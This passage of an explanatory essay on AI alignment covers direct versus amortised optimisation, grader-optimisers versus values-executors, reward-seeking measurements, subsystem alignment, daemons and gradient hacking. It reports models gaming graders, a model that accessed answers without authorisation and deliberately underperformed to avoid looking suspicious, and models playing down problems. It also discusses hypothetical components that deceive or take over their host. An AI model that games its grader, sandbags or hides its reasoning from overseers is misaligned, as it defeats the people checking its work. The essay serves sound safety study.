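The limit can also protect a system from errors in its score. Suppose a fourth route, D, floods, but the component mistakenly scores it 1.0. The habit produces D once in 1,000 suggestions. With four suggestions per trip, the robot drives into the flood on 0.4% of trips. With 1,000 suggestions it does so on 63% of trips, and with full search on every trip. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a similar general result for language models that pick their best answer with an imperfect reward model (a network trained to score answers). Drawing too many samples makes the chosen answer worse, and the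 result depends on how much probability the original model gives to good answers.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves that its policy already favours. When the researchers used a search that expanded every option in turn instead, performance fell sharply. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, five steps of the new search were enough to try every available move, and the program then took the one with the highest value. It did substantially worse than when it followed its policy without searching. This happened even with a perfect simulator of the game, when the value function was the only learned part in use. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the values were unreliable for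 moves the policy rarely made. If so, a score that works well for the options a policy favours may still be a poor guide to other options.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The searching robot and its imitator illustrate a distinction that *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, brought into debates about AI safety. A direct optimiser works out a solution afresh in each new situation. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to solutions in advance, and then just applies it. (To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses.) For a delivery address x, the two robots compute

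direct: y*(x) = the route y with the highest score(x, y)

amortised: g_φ(x) ≈ y*(x)

Here g is a network whose parameters φ come from training on many addresses. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) defines amortised optimisation the same way, as training a function to predict approximate solutions instead of solving each problem separately. This distinction is about when the optimising happens, while the one between selection and control is about whether a process compares options at all.

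Developers can use the same score in either way. A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gave the example of a reward model for a language model. In rejection sampling, the language model generates many answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is used to adjust the language model's parameters during training, and afterwards the language model answers in a single attempt without it. *GoldenStart* (2026) turns the first kind of use into the second. It starts with a policy that converts random noise into an action. One could improve this policy by trying many noise samples and keeping the one whose action has the highest estimated value. *GoldenStart* instead trains a generator to supply good noise directly, so the system no longer has to make this selection every time it acts.

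Reweighting can also be done during training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the courier's formula as a target for training language-model agents. The habit is the version of the model that generated the training attempts, the score might be an automatic checker's verdict, and training fits the new model to the reweighted probabilities. Once the model has learned these probabilities, it can choose accordingly without the checker. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a model uses a score when it acts.

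Tests of MuZero show how much an evaluator can contribute during training before it stops being used to choose moves. Hamrick and colleagues tested the program on eight tasks, scoring an untrained network as 0% and the full program as 100%. A version that searched only one step ahead in training, and not at all when tested, had a median score of 46.7%. A version that used the full search throughout training, but followed its policy alone when tested, reached 90.3%. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search during testing. When the network follows its policy alone, it still outputs a value for each situation, which an observer could read, but no search uses that value to compare moves.

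The difference matters most when circumstances change. If a landslide blocks route A and the component lowers its score to 0.1, the searching robot switches to B on the next trip. The imitator keeps going to A unless its training has prepared it for landslides. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues more generally that, with enough computation, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortised one is likely to stay close to it, which probably makes amortised systems much safer. One commenter objected that developers tend to use extra computation to generate more experience. If that experience includes the unwelcome solutions a direct optimiser would have found, the amortised policy will learn them too.

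An amortised policy may also still use a score. The essay describes mesa-optimisation as the possibility that training such a mapping produces a direct optimiser somewhere inside it. "Amortised" describes how a policy was produced, and only an intervention like the swap can show whether the policy still uses a score.

Even then, the answer may hold only for the situations tested. According to the essay, most systems that plan also use learned shortcuts, and people act largely on habit when a task is familiar or they are under mental load, but can plan when the task is new and they have the energy. A robot like this might behave as the imitator on its usual round and as the searcher in an unfamiliar town.

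### Scores that only an observer computes

An observer can also describe a policy by a score that nothing inside it represents. The usual tool for this is the soft-optimal relation:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally. V(s) equals τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), summed over the available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent is only softly optimal because it sometimes takes worse actions, more often when the temperature τ is high. This is the reweighting rule with a habit that gives every action equal weight.

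An agent could use the relation to choose an action by computing Q for each one and turning the results into probabilities. An observer who knows the probabilities can also calculate Q from them, using Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log π(a|s). For the courier robot that follows its habit and ignores its score, with τ = 1 and V = 0, the logarithms of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 give values of −3.00 for A, −0.22 for B and −1.90 for C. Converting these values back into probabilities returns the original 5%, 80% and 15%. The robot therefore behaves as if it valued B most and A least, although it never computed these values and the component inside it ranks A first and C last.

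The same calculation works for any policy that gives every action some probability. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that a language model is always soft-optimal for some reward function, with its logits as the values Q. They add that this reward function may not be smooth or well behaved. The logits exist inside the network, and changing them changes what it writes. But they are the last step before the model picks a token, so calling them values doesn't show whether the model compared any outcomes to compute them. If every language model is soft-optimal for some reward function, then soft-optimality can't be evidence that a model has a mesa-objective.

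Nor does the policy determine which reward function the observer should attribute to it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the observer can choose any value function v, however strange, and find exactly one reward function f that fits both it and the policy:

f(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

In this formula, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on the future. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, leaving n free. The courier might take route B because the road is smooth, or because B ends next to a charging station. Both explanations fit its deliveries, but they predict different routes if someone moves the charging station to the end of A.

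Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can identify its reward function up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the agent acts soft-optimally for the same reward in each environment. The imitator might violate this assumption, because after a change it may keep using old solutions that no longer earn the reward it was trained on.

Scores of this kind can still be useful. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares a trained agent's probabilities with those of the reference model that its training kept it close to. For an optimal policy, the logarithm of their ratio, multiplied by the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference, gives the advantage of each step, which is the value of taking that step minus the value of the situation in which it is taken. For the courier with b = 10, the log-ratios between its choices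 and its habit are 2.41 for A, −0.59 for B and −4.59 for C. The gaps between them are 3 and 4, exactly ten times the gaps between the scores. But the log-ratios would be the same for a robot that had learned these probabilities in training and then lost the scoring component, so they show what the training favoured but not whether the robot still uses the scores to choose.

An observer's score can also begin to drive behaviour if someone connects it to action. Rafailov and colleagues worked with models trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of better and worse answers without training a separate reward model. The answers improved when they added a search that extends several partial answers at once and favours those to which the model assigns higher likelihoods. The search uses these likelihoods as scores to choose between answers, which the model did not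 do on its own.

Xu and colleagues also used the soft-optimal relation to motivate their search for neurons that predict success. They presented it as an intuition, not a proof, that a capable policy may implicitly encode value. They looked for neurons that track the chance that the model, continuing as it is, reaches a right answer, which differs from the V in the formula. In the formula, V(s) is the same for every action available in s, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest. A component that tracks only the value of the current situation could therefore be perfectly accurate and still play no part in picking the next token. To choose by value, the model would have to estimate the value of the situation that each option leads to and compare the results.

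## Using an evaluation and aiming at a high evaluation

Suppose the courier robot learns that its scoring component wrongly gives the flooded route D the highest rating. A robot that aims to deliver parcels will avoid D, while one that aims for high ratings will take it. On ordinary days the two kinds of robot would behave alike.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out this distinction in a series of essays in 2022. A grader-optimiser aims to get a high score for its plans from an evaluator. A values-executor pursues what it values and may use evaluations to do so. On Turner's account, someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser, but someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is.

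### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been neglecting his schoolwork. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well ("value-child"), or about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour ("evaluation-child").

Evaluation-child chooses between plans using a mental model of his mother. The model rates each plan for hard work and for good behaviour, and he carries out the plan with the highest total. At first he works as hard as value-child. But his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and as he gets to know her better, his model of her starts to slightly overrate plans that involve being near the gym. He spends more time there and less on his work. Much later, when he is far cleverer, he discovers that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return 10 million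 instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child might notice the same trick, but he has no reason to use it because scribbling isn't hard work.

Evaluation-child never has to deceive his actual mother, because the ratings come from his model of her. Turner's argument is therefore separate from the worry that an AI will tamper with the machinery that computes its reward. It is also not an objection to grading a model during training.

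### Why the highest-rated plan is often a mistake

Suppose an agent aims for high ratings from a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. The grader judges most plans well, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and it will badly overrate some of them. The number of diamonds a plan can produce limits the rating it deserves, but a mistaken rating has no such limit, so the highest ratings are likely to be mistakes. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to reject these plans if it recognises them, whereas an agent that wants ratings has a reason to look for them, and will find more of them the better it understands the grader. If the designers add a rule against suspicious plans, they only create a new grader, and the agent can look for plans that it overrates.

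A milder form of the problem affects anyone who chooses by imperfect estimates. The optimiser's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Write each estimate as the true value plus an error:

estimate(i) = value(i) + error(i), where the errors average zero

Picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive, so the error of the chosen option is above zero on average.

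For example, suppose the plans' true values and the errors in their estimates both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-looking of 10 plans has an average estimate of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The wider search overestimates its chosen plan by more but still finds a better one, and anyone who knows the typical size of the errors can correct for them by halving every estimate. This correction fails if a few plans are wildly overrated, as the flooded route was. A wide enough search will find a worthless plan with an estimate of 1,000, which even after halving still beats every plan with an ordinary error.

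Turner accepted that nobody can avoid the curse completely, but argued that it comes in degrees. A researcher who is grumpy while considering one of three projects may choose a slightly worse project. A search through every possible plan runs into the evaluator's worst errors, and a grader-optimiser looks for them. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

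### How an agent could value diamonds

In Turner's alternative, values are influences on decisions, which he calls shards, each active in only some situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small rules, such as "if hungry and low on sugar, and candy seems obtainable, plan to get some". If one of these rules disappeared, the person would still value candy. There may be no single number in their head that they could maximise. If they searched for whatever made the candy rules fire most strongly, they would probably find some strange stimulus rather than a life full of candy.

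Turner also sketched a planner for an agent that values diamonds:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing. A world model predicts the consequences, and a "diamond shard" scores them.
2. Generate five possible changes to the plan.
3. For each change, predict the consequences of the changed plan and score them. Adopt the first change that beats the current score.
4. Repeat until no suggested change helps, then carry out the plan.

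(At the third step, the published code feeds the old plan to the world model instead of the changed one, evidently by mistake, since its comments describe the procedure above.)

The diamond shard's scores determine which changes the agent adopts, so they drive its behaviour. If training had produced this planner, it would be a mesa-optimiser, with predicted diamonds as its mesa-objective.

Turner expected such an agent to avoid the worst of the optimiser's curse because it can also plan what to think about. Suppose it could imagine, in detail, a superintelligence that would talk it into giving a worthless plan an enormous score. Before starting, the agent can predict that this line of thought leads to few diamonds, so it thinks about better ways of making diamonds instead. It isn't trying to be fooled, though it still can be, either by accident or by someone who feeds it false observations.

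### What Shah and Byrnes objected to

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the pseudocode was an ordinary planner of the kind Turner was warning against. He asked why it wasn't a grader-optimiser, with the world model and the diamond shard together as its grader, since its loop looks for changes that raise the shard's output. Turner replied that using a grader to choose between plans differs from making plans about what the grader will output. He compared the planner to gradient descent, which lowers a loss at each step but is poorly described as aiming at the lowest possible loss, because it does not reliably reach it. He also admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction and had relied on examples.

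To turn the planner into a grader-optimiser, Turner first proposed changing only the score:

values-executor: score(plan) = predicted number of diamonds

grader-optimiser: score(plan) = predicted output of a diamond grader

Shah pointed out that the two have the same form. Each reads one quantity off the predicted future, and the planner around it is unchanged. How badly the second agent behaves then depends on how easy the diamond grader is to trick. A grader might work well if it examined the reasoning behind each plan and gave low ratings to plans that would lead to it being tricked later.

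Shah was right that neither a scorer nor a search is enough to make an agent a grader-optimiser. The two agents differ in what their scores track. A later comment explained this in terms of an agent's map of the world, where its goal has to be either at the diamonds or at a small picture of its own evaluator giving a high output. It is almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a hedonist works out how to have good feelings about their own thoughts and does whatever leads to them.

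Turner then added that changing the score would not be enough, because plan generation and grading develop together. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about different things. An agent reinforced for high outputs from a diamond grader would have learned a lot about that grader, and might readily think of the plan "study how the grader works". An agent reinforced for diamonds would not have the habit of thinking of such plans.

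In this example, Turner said, the diamond grader is "just an evaluative submodule which usually lays dormant". Another component chooses plans by predicting how the grader would rate them. If someone found the grader with a probe and raised its output while the agent was choosing, the agent's choice wouldn't change, because the agent isn't using the grader at that point. Yet everything the agent does is aimed at a high rating from that grader, and its behaviour would change if it came to believe that the grader preferred something else.

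Shah agreed with most of these details but didn't see how they changed the conclusion. If training history makes the difference, the argument should be about which histories produce which agents. Turner proposed taking a pretrained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. But a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for the real thing will reinforce an interest in pictures. A trainer who rewards the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" may end up with an agent that fills the universe with clear quartz. Shah also imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrols in increasingly hard courses, and gets steadily worse grades.

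Turner's candy example doesn't answer this. It makes a good case that a value can survive losing some of its parts, but the quartz-maker has all its parts and the wrong target. Shah did not show that avoiding wrong targets in values is as hard as avoiding errors in graders, and said he was uncertain which approach would fail more gracefully. Turner guessed that he and Shah mostly disagreed about how difficult each approach was, but Shah replied that he still had no definition of "grader-optimiser" clear enough to tell which step of Turner's argument he rejected.

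Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change, ignore whether a plan seems "sketchy", and face an enormous range of plans. He said a grader could instead consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and would still work if a few were missing. He also questioned who counts as being fooled, since if a programmer's idea of diamonds differs from the AI's, the same action may look to the programmer like exploiting a loophole and to the AI like a clever way of making diamonds. Turner replied that he meant agents that mainly or only optimise the grader's output, and he attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. This answers Byrnes's first point, since a values-executor may contain a grader made of a billion patterns. It does not answer his second, because the programmer still has to get the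 AI's idea of diamonds right.

Another commenter expected values-executors to be only a stage in an agent's development. If a pandemic sends value-child to live on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother, his old habits of hard work no longer fit. He can cope by noticing that he values hard work, making it an explicit goal, and planning for it directly. A very capable agent might do this with all its values and then maximise the result. It would still pursue hard work rather than ratings of hard work, but its wide search would again expose it to much of the optimiser's curse.

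### How an experiment could tell them apart

An experimenter could teach a diamond-making agent that its grader now rates quartz highly. A grader-optimiser should switch to quartz, and a values-executor should keep making diamonds unless it takes the new ratings as evidence about what it ought to make. To test Turner's claim about plan generation, the experimenter could train one agent on diamonds and another on a grader's output, turn off the scoring in both, and read their plans. If Turner is right, the second agent should still suggest studying the grader. Neither experiment would show which kind of agent is easier to make safe, which was most of what Turner and Shah disagreed about.

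The study of OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues resembles the first experiment. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain, changing one belief is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes the user likes it too, or simply because it has just read so much about it. So they set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, and fine-tune two copies of the model on opposite stories:

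grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers the opposite) − (rate of f when their preferences are reversed)

Here f is some feature of the model's behaviour. In the promise-breaking test described earlier, the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding preferences, such as whether to write a loop in long or short form. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during o3's training. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that training did not just make the model more obedient to everyone it had read about. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership.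 On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a fourth version to cheat on tests. That version's average gap on one coding preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to change the models' beliefs because telling a model what the grader wants can backfire. In one of their transcripts, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. Anyone who looked only at its choice would have classed it as loyal to users.

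A large gap shows that beliefs about the grader drive behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model wants approval for its own sake. The model may, for example, please the grader to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, so a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

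The gap also doesn't show that a model searches for its grader's mistakes, as evaluation-child does. Some cases come closer to showing this. One o3 checkpoint added irrelevant string-processing code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are selected transcripts, so they show that models sometimes take the grader into account when planning, but not how often.

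Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* groups reward-seeking with similar motives under the name "fitness-seeking". A reward-seeker wants a high reward for its current task. Other fitness-seekers might want each of their actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy them. The essay describes early signs of such motives in models that write code to pass specific test cases, train on the test set or play down problems, although it calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". It predicts that much of the danger will come from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. Turner's definition, which requires the grader's output to be the main or only goal, would exclude many of these models.

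In some ways, a fitness-seeker should be easier to manage than an AI with long-term plans of its own. Developers can often satisfy it with few resources, and one copy may have no reason to protect another. Developers may even be able to redirect it just by telling it truthfully about a new reward. But the optimiser's curse returns wherever work is hard to check. Redwood Research warns of safety research that is bad but looks excellent on every easy measure. Fitness-seeking could explain such work, but so could a lack of skill in areas where training gave the model little feedback.

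### Awareness of graders that models leave unspoken

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention graders. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of a task. Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, it increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. A model can metagame without seeking reward, because it can think about its grader and then ignore it.

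By the time OpenAI deployed o3, metagaming in the log test had fallen from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On another test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes a longer investigation in which Anthropic used a tool to translate internal activity into text and checked the results with linear probes. Digital Applied (2026),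 a company blog, gives the card's figures for coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. About 24% of training episodes in those environments contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% it was actively exploitative. The 24% can't be compared directly with the 5% for Opus 4.8, because it comes from environments with an unusually high risk.

Most of this grader awareness appears to be a passive belief that someone will grade the work, but in some episodes Anthropic found evidence that the model was deliberately acting to satisfy a grader it assumed was there. Anthropic also found that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against the representation of grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. The representation therefore drives at least some of the model's behaviour, though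 the code itself may not have changed.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, towards automated grading made it more willing to take violent actions and more Machiavellian, while steering it towards human grading had the opposite effect. The steering direction was the difference in the model's activity between paired prompts that differed in whether a machine or a human would grade the answer. The researchers are not sure how to interpret the result. The model might expect automated graders to care only about results, and be following the preferences it imagines they have. Or the direction might carry associations with machines or with the absence of people, and have little to do with scores. To separate these explanations, someone could teach the model that automated graders punish violence, then steer it in the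 same direction again.

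## When one part of a model works against the rest

In the cases so far, a model either used its evaluator or tried to please it. A component could also have its own goal and pursue it at the expense of the rest of the model. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the problem of preventing this "subsystem alignment". They study agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is made of parts, and it may have adversaries inside as well as outside.

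### Subgoals, pointers and search

Demski and Garrabrant think an agent's parts could end up working against each other without anyone intending it, because an agent often has to split a task into subgoals. For example, an agent that builds houses might assign the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem's goal covers only the stairs, it may aim for splendid stairs even if they ruin the house.

The subsystem could be made to pursue stairs only as part of a house. If it had the whole goal of building the house, its task would be no smaller than the original one, so it needs a simpler pointer to that goal, such as the wider system's approval. It can then succeed by getting the wider system to rate the stairs as good. This is Turner's grader-optimiser problem inside a single agent.

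Search is the third source of trouble. An agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem may try many possible solutions, and the best one it finds may itself be a pseudo-aligned optimiser, like the maze agent that heads for red objects. Here, though, the optimiser may be only one component of a larger agent. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it may not be very hard to align subsystems that people or the agent design deliberately. But they don't think anyone can design every subsystem deliberately, since solving a new problem requires trial and error at some point.

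Demski and Garrabrant advise against relying on an agent to control its parts by being cleverer than they are, without a strong account of why this will always be possible. They imagine an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the other, fooling the other may become easier than doing well.

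A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier version of this material, asked how the belief-forming part could be too strong. Garrabrant answered that if that part's goal were to make the agent's beliefs match the world, it might accept some short-term errors to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It could then make the world more predictable by destroying everything surprising. Garrabrant called this scenario "pretty unrealistic", and thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to pursue exactly the goal its programmers had given one part.

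Rohin Shah objected in the same comments that a subgoal doesn't have to be open-ended. It can come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a preference for normal strategies. For example, Shah tries to write good blog posts without rechecking every word or making each sentence as informative as possible. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, described a machine-learning model at work that could only choose which items to show a user, and argued that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it, as long as the replacement could still only make that choice.

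These are good replies for parts that somebody designed. But if a component forms by accident during training, nobody has given it a time limit or decided which other parts of the network it can affect.

### Optimisation daemons

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* (about 2016, according to the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name) uses "daemon" for an optimiser that results from heavy optimisation of another system. Its main example is humanity. Natural selection favoured DNA that copied itself, and eventually produced brains that pursue goals of their own. These goals used to correlate with having descendants, but the correlation weakened once people began to share ideas and their circumstances changed.

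In Arbital's other example, an advanced AI heavily optimises one of its internal systems and is suddenly "taken over" by a daemon whose goal is to maximise something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The article treats the two examples as the same phenomenon, but this daemon has to overcome the AI that contains it, whereas people did not have to seize control of natural selection from within.

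Arbital lists four conditions, any one of which would prevent daemons. The optimisation could be reliably too weak to create them. The space of possible solutions could be too limited to contain one, and Arbital's example is a three-layer network with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons. The AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid creating separate reasoners, or it could create only reasoners that share all its goals and safety properties. Today's language models have dozens of layers, so the three-layer example gives little reason to think they are too limited to contain a daemon.

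### A search that builds its own obstacle

John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) suggests how something like a daemon could get started without any planning. It compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hilly surface, where height stands for the loss, the error that training reduces. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it. When two small bumps push it in different directions, it follows one of them, so over time it tends to roll alongside the bumps that steer it best. If these lead to taller bumps of the same kind, the bumps eventually become walls. The ball then rolls slowly along an almost flat valley, although there is much lower ground beyond the walls.

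Wentworth calls such a pattern a demon and finds similar ones outside computing. For example, a company searches for profit imperfectly, by trying things that appeal to its managers. Some of those things, such as changing how the company evaluates managers, make it even easier to look good without making money.

In February 2020, a reader of the post simulated the ball with a function of 17 variables, x₀ to x₁₆:

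L(x) = −x₀ + ε · Σ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x), summed over j from 1 to 16

Gradient descent lowers L, so the first term pushes x₀ steadily upwards. Each "splotch" is a repeating pattern of hills made from five random waves, and pattern j gets stronger as xⱼ moves away from zero. All the variables start at zero, so at first no hills are in the way. But some patterns have ridges that turn part of the movement in x₀ into movement in their own xⱼ. This strengthens the pattern, which then diverts even more movement.

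For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other variables wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and by about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley. The slope in the direction of x₀ shows how this can happen:

∂L/∂x₀ = −1 + ε · Σ xⱼ · ∂splotchⱼ/∂x₀

The upward push on x₀ disappears when the second term reaches 1. Since ε was 0.0025, the sum has to reach 400. It starts at 0, and it can get that high only because the search itself moves the xⱼ such a long way.

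The person who ran the simulation agreed that it was contrived, with the strengthening effect built in, and that it gave little evidence of how common demons are. The original graphs show a single run. Another reader got similar behaviour with just one xⱼ, and a third suspected that the search had got stuck on the first suitable ridge, without any competition between patterns. Someone also tried 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps, and the search again seemed to be heading for a minimum, but this is still tiny compared with a language model.

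If there was no competition, the demon is hard to tell apart from an ordinary local minimum, a point from which every small step leads uphill. The Alignment Newsletter raised the same doubt about Wentworth's post, noting that machine-learning researchers had already studied local minima. Wentworth told a commenter that demons need a process that selects bumps for how well they steer, and that it was still unclear which surfaces would allow such a process.

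Even if the patterns did compete, none of them scores outcomes or represents anything about the search. The simulation shows that gradient descent can build up an obstacle to its own progress, which is very different from a component having a goal and taking control of a network to pursue it.

### What a component would need to take over

To take over a model, a component would need to influence the model's outputs. In the courier robot that follows its habit, the scorer has no such influence, however highly it rates route A. The component would also have to persist under training. If other parts of the model can resist or correct it, it would need information about them to produce outputs that achieve its objective.

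Some real systems have met some of the conditions on this list. Lenat (1983) described Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. Whenever the program came up with a promising conjecture, one rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. LessWrong's article on Eurisko explains that this made the program use the rule more often. The rule's rating rose to almost the maximum of 999. The rule had influence and persisted, but it contained no model of the rest of the program. A commenter on Wentworth's post bet that if Eurisko had run forever, it would have stayed stuck with this rule and never produced a superintelligence.

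Genes can also spread at the expense of the organism they belong to. Normally, a gene variant that an animal inherited from one parent ends up in half of its sperm or eggs. Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) describes the t haplotype, a cluster of genes in mice that spreads by poisoning sperm that don't carry it, even though the sperm that do carry it swim badly. Most animals and plants have some protection against such clusters because they reshuffle their genes in every generation, which often separates genes that work together. Elmore notes that gradient descent has no direct equivalent of this.

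### Pressure from training

Natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, so a harmful gene can survive if the organism's other genes are good enough. *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) points out that gradient descent, by contrast, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters together. If one component makes another give wrong answers, training weakens the first component, the connection between them, and the second component's sensitivity to the signal. Having been useful earlier doesn't protect the harmful component, because each update depends only on the current loss.

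A small example shows the pressure at work. Suppose a network's output is the right answer plus an error w · h, where h is the signal from a harmful component and w is the strength of the connection that carries it. Treat both as numbers that training can adjust directly. If the loss is half the squared error, (wh)²/2, a step of size α changes them as follows:

w ← w − α · w · h²

h ← h − α · h · w²

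If w and h both start at 1 and α is 0.1, they both fall to 0.9, so a single step reduces the error from 1 to 0.81. But if the component sends no signal on any of the training data, h is 0 there and neither number changes, however large w is. The component costs nothing in training, so training does nothing about it. If an unfamiliar input later activates it, the error comes through at full strength. (Many training methods also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which would gradually weaken an unused connection.)

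The reply also fails in other cases. On a very flat part of the loss surface, a harmful component may raise the loss so little that it lasts for a whole training run. Some networks contain parts that updates can't reach. *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* limits its argument to training in which the model's outputs don't affect the data it later learns from. This excludes reinforcement learning, which developers now use on most leading language models. Some researchers have also proposed that a model might influence its own training through its behaviour.

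The argument also doesn't rule out Wentworth's valley. Gradient descent removes what makes the loss worse than it would be at nearby parameter settings, but in the simulation the better settings were far away. The confidence expressed in the post also rests partly on failed attempts to build a counterexample by hand, and by the post's own account, those failures might only reflect a lack of creativity.

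A part with an ulterior motive may also require extra computation. The forum post *Open question* imagines a daemon that makes good predictions only because it has worked out that bad predictors don't survive. A smaller circuit could predict well without this reasoning. If training selected the smallest circuit that performs the task, that circuit would seem not to contain the daemon.

In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that a tight limit on computation can also favour goals that differ from the intended one. People evolved to want tasty food and friends, which used to help them have descendants, because working out how to act from that goal alone would have taken too much thought. They still want these things in environments where they no longer help. The post's author agreed, and said the efficiency argument could apply only to daemons that do the task as a means to something else, such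 as survival. The author later accepted that even a minimal circuit might contain a deceptive optimiser if the circuit itself learns while it runs.

Gradient descent and the pressure for efficiency therefore both work against a component that uses computation to resist the rest of the model during training. They do little to remove a component that is useful in training but harmful in other settings. Training has already given such a component influence over what the model does, so it can cause harm without taking over the rest of the model.

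### Steered optimisers

Parts of a model can also conflict when engineers built both on purpose. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, describes an AI in which programmers write a planner that learns about the world and acts in it, and a separate system that monitors the planner and steers it with rewards or other signals. In Hubinger and colleagues' scenario, training produces the planning algorithm. Byrnes's programmers know the algorithm because they wrote it, but they don't know what goals the planner will develop. They can't write a goal such as "make paperclips" into the code because the planner starts without a concept of a paperclip.

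Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with the neocortex as the planner and the subcortex (the structures beneath it) as the steering system. If someone tries a new food and finds it delicious, the subcortex has in effect given them a new goal. They may then use all their intelligence to pursue it, for example by switching to a shop that sells the food.

In later writing, Byrnes divides the work further by adding "thought assessors", which learn to predict what the steering system will do. Simplified, the loop runs as follows:

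1. The planner thinks of something it could do.
2. The assessors predict, from past experience, how much reward this would lead to.
3. The steering system, whose rules the programmers wrote, uses the predictions to accept or reject the thought. If it rejects the thought, the planner tries another. If it accepts the thought, the planner develops it or acts on it.
4. The steering system computes the actual reward, and the assessors adjust their predictions to fit it better.
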